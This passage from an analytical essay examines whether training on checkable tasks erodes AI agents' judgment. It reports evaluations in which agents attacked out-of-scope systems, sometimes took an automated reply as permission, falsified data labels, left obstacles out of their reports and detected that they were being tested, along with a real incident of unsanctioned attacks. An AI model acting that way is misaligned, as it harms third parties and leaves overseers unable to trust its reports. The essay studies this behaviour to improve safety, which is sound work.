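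AISI's result points the opposite way from OpenAI's test with the planted system, although both tests gave the agent a hard hacking problem and a tempting target outside its scope. This is possibly because AISI counted completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness. For example, if both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Sol completed 21% of its attempts and Astra 97%, they would complete attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs. Those rates are almost exactly what AISI found, but they would reflect no difference in judgment.

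That is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often than the earlier models. Some of these activities also take skill, but less than a complete attack does. Attempts, even clumsy ones, are a better measure of judgment than successes. Astra's worse record on completed attacks still indicates greater danger, whatever the reason for it.

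AISI ran the tests with Astra's cyber classifiers, which are separate filters that block harmful activity, switched off. The result therefore overstates how often the public product would do this. But filters don't improve a model's judgment, and if AISI treated all the models alike, the missing filters can't explain the difference between them.

OpenAI reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% must come from a different set of runs, or a different way of counting, than the 29.2% that AISI published later in September. Astra was good at following a written limit but much worse at inferring an unwritten one, as one would expect from a model with more skill than judgment. The two attacks that occurred under the more explicit instructions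 are hard to blame on ambiguity.

When it came to permission, Astra, the newer model, was better than Sol and GPT-5.5 at noticing the limits of its authority but no better at respecting them. It asked the user for approval in 81% of a subset of runs that were especially likely to elicit attacks, whereas Help Net Security reports that Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgment, and Astra sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

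### Poor foresight, poor motives or a mistaken belief

According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. This looks more like the indifferent agent in the hospital example than the ignorant one.

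But the target was simulated, so attacking it really was harmless. Astra often considered that it might be, and sometimes found errors in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had worked out that nobody could be hurt, it still disobeyed its instructions, but it didn't misjudge the consequences. AISI treats this as the main limitation of its result and has been running further experiments on it.

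Anthropic also reports four incidents in which Claude models believed they were in a simulation without internet access because their instructions said so. In fact, a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. An agent that is 95% sure its surroundings are fake still takes a 5% risk of attacking someone real, and an agent with good judgment would consider that risk.

In another real case, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber test. OpenAI explains that AISI's instructions listed the networks the agents could attack but didn't say how they could use the open internet. AISI considers this omission a possible cause. The agents showed poor judgment, but the people who wrote the specification also failed, and a more careful specification might have prevented the incident.

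One of Apollo's experiments comes close to separating ignorance of harm from indifference to it. In a simulated research task about AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at its earlier rate. The explanation apparently changed Astra's behavior, so Astra was not wholly indifferent to the harm. But the explanation might also have made the test easier to recognize, and Apollo's warning about suspicious models applies here too.

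### The model OpenAI held back

The clearest reported case of judgment getting worse while skill improved is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company shelved in late September 2026, before its planned October release. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that the model showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behavior than its predecessor did.

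Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. But it could also carry on without asking permission and use outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the balance between persistence and staying in scope was hard to find.

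Suppose an agent meets ten obstacles in a week. Seven are technical faults that it should work around, and three are limits that it should respect. An agent that always presses on gets past all seven faults but breaks all three limits, while one that always stops breaks no limits but leaves seven jobs unfinished. Training that only makes the agent more persistent moves it from always stopping toward always pressing on. To handle both kinds of obstacle well, it has to tell a fault from a limit, and a verifier that checks only whether the job got done doesn't reward it for learning the difference.

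This fits the argument about verifiable rewards fairly well, but the public evidence describes the regression without giving scores, and OpenAI said it still had to investigate the cause. The case also shows a risk of comparing only released models, since anyone who did so would miss this decline. OpenAI's decision about what to release protected users, but it also makes it harder to work out what the training tends to produce.

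OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated.

In thezvi's view, similar scores mean that developers are losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. This claim of a shortfall is plausible. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network in little more than a third of the time its predecessor needed, so a lapse of judgment could now do damage sooner. But nobody has established how much more judgment a model needs when it hacks faster. It is better established that hacking skill improved between these two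 models while measured judgment mostly didn't.

OpenAI's recent models therefore don't follow one trend. Results on most of the company's own tests improved a good deal from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, while results on AISI's test got worse. GPT-6.1 did worse than GPT-6, and GPT-6.2 roughly returned to GPT-6's level. These models also come from one company over a short period, and other companies may have done better or worse.

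### Whether verifiable rewards are the cause

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RLVR. Between Sol and Astra, OpenAI changed its alignment work at every stage, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of attempts in reinforcement learning. It trained Astra on examples of common sense in a model acting on its own, and it penalized cheating and unauthorized actions during training. Astra's restraint on the planted system may well result from those penalties. If so, it is evidence that developers can train some judgment deliberately, but not that practice on checkable tasks produces judgment as a by-product.

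The unfavorable evidence is also hard to trace to a single cause. GPT-6.1 may have acted outside its permitted scope because a verifier rewarded finished tasks, because OpenAI had pushed too hard against laziness by some other means, or for an unrelated reason. The controlled experiments with small models come closer to isolating the effect of the reward, but they tested how models answer questions, not how an agent acts when it could harm someone.

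A better experiment would combine the two approaches:

1. Take one model that has finished pretraining and basic instruction tuning, and make several copies.
2. Train one copy with RLVR on coding and hacking tasks. Train another on the same tasks, for the same number of steps, with a reward that also penalizes unauthorized actions. Have a third imitate successful attempts at those tasks, and leave a fourth as it was.
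3. Repeat each kind of training several times with different random choices, because a single run might turn out well or badly by luck.
4. Save a version of each copy at regular intervals, and test every version for both skill and judgment.
5. In the judgment tests, give every version an easy way to do harm, such as a working password for a system it has no permission to use. Count attempts as well as successes.
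6. In half of those tests, state plainly what the harm would be.

Because the hack is easy, greater skill at hacking won't be mistaken for worse judgment. Stating the harm helps show whether a model that hacks didn't know about the harm or didn't care. If the copy trained to imitate successful attempts became just as reckless as the copy trained with RLVR, the tasks would be a likelier cause than the verifiable reward.

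If RLVR damages judgment, unauthorized attempts should become more common the longer the first copy trains. If its gains don't carry over to judgment, the rate should stay about the same while skill rises. If practice on checkable tasks improves judgment, the rate should fall, even though nobody penalized those attempts. Detecting a change from 5% to 10% takes about 430 test runs per version, which is fewer than AISI used for each wording of its instructions. Most of the cost comes from repeating the training, which is necessary because even thousands of tests on one trained model provide very little evidence about the method that produced it.

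Companies could already do part of this. OpenAI tracked how often Astra reasoned about its graders as training went on, and found a slight increase that varied with the training data. Testing saved versions of a model for unauthorized actions in the same way would show whether restraint rises or falls during reinforcement learning. Separating the effect of the verifier from that of the tasks would still require the additional copies.
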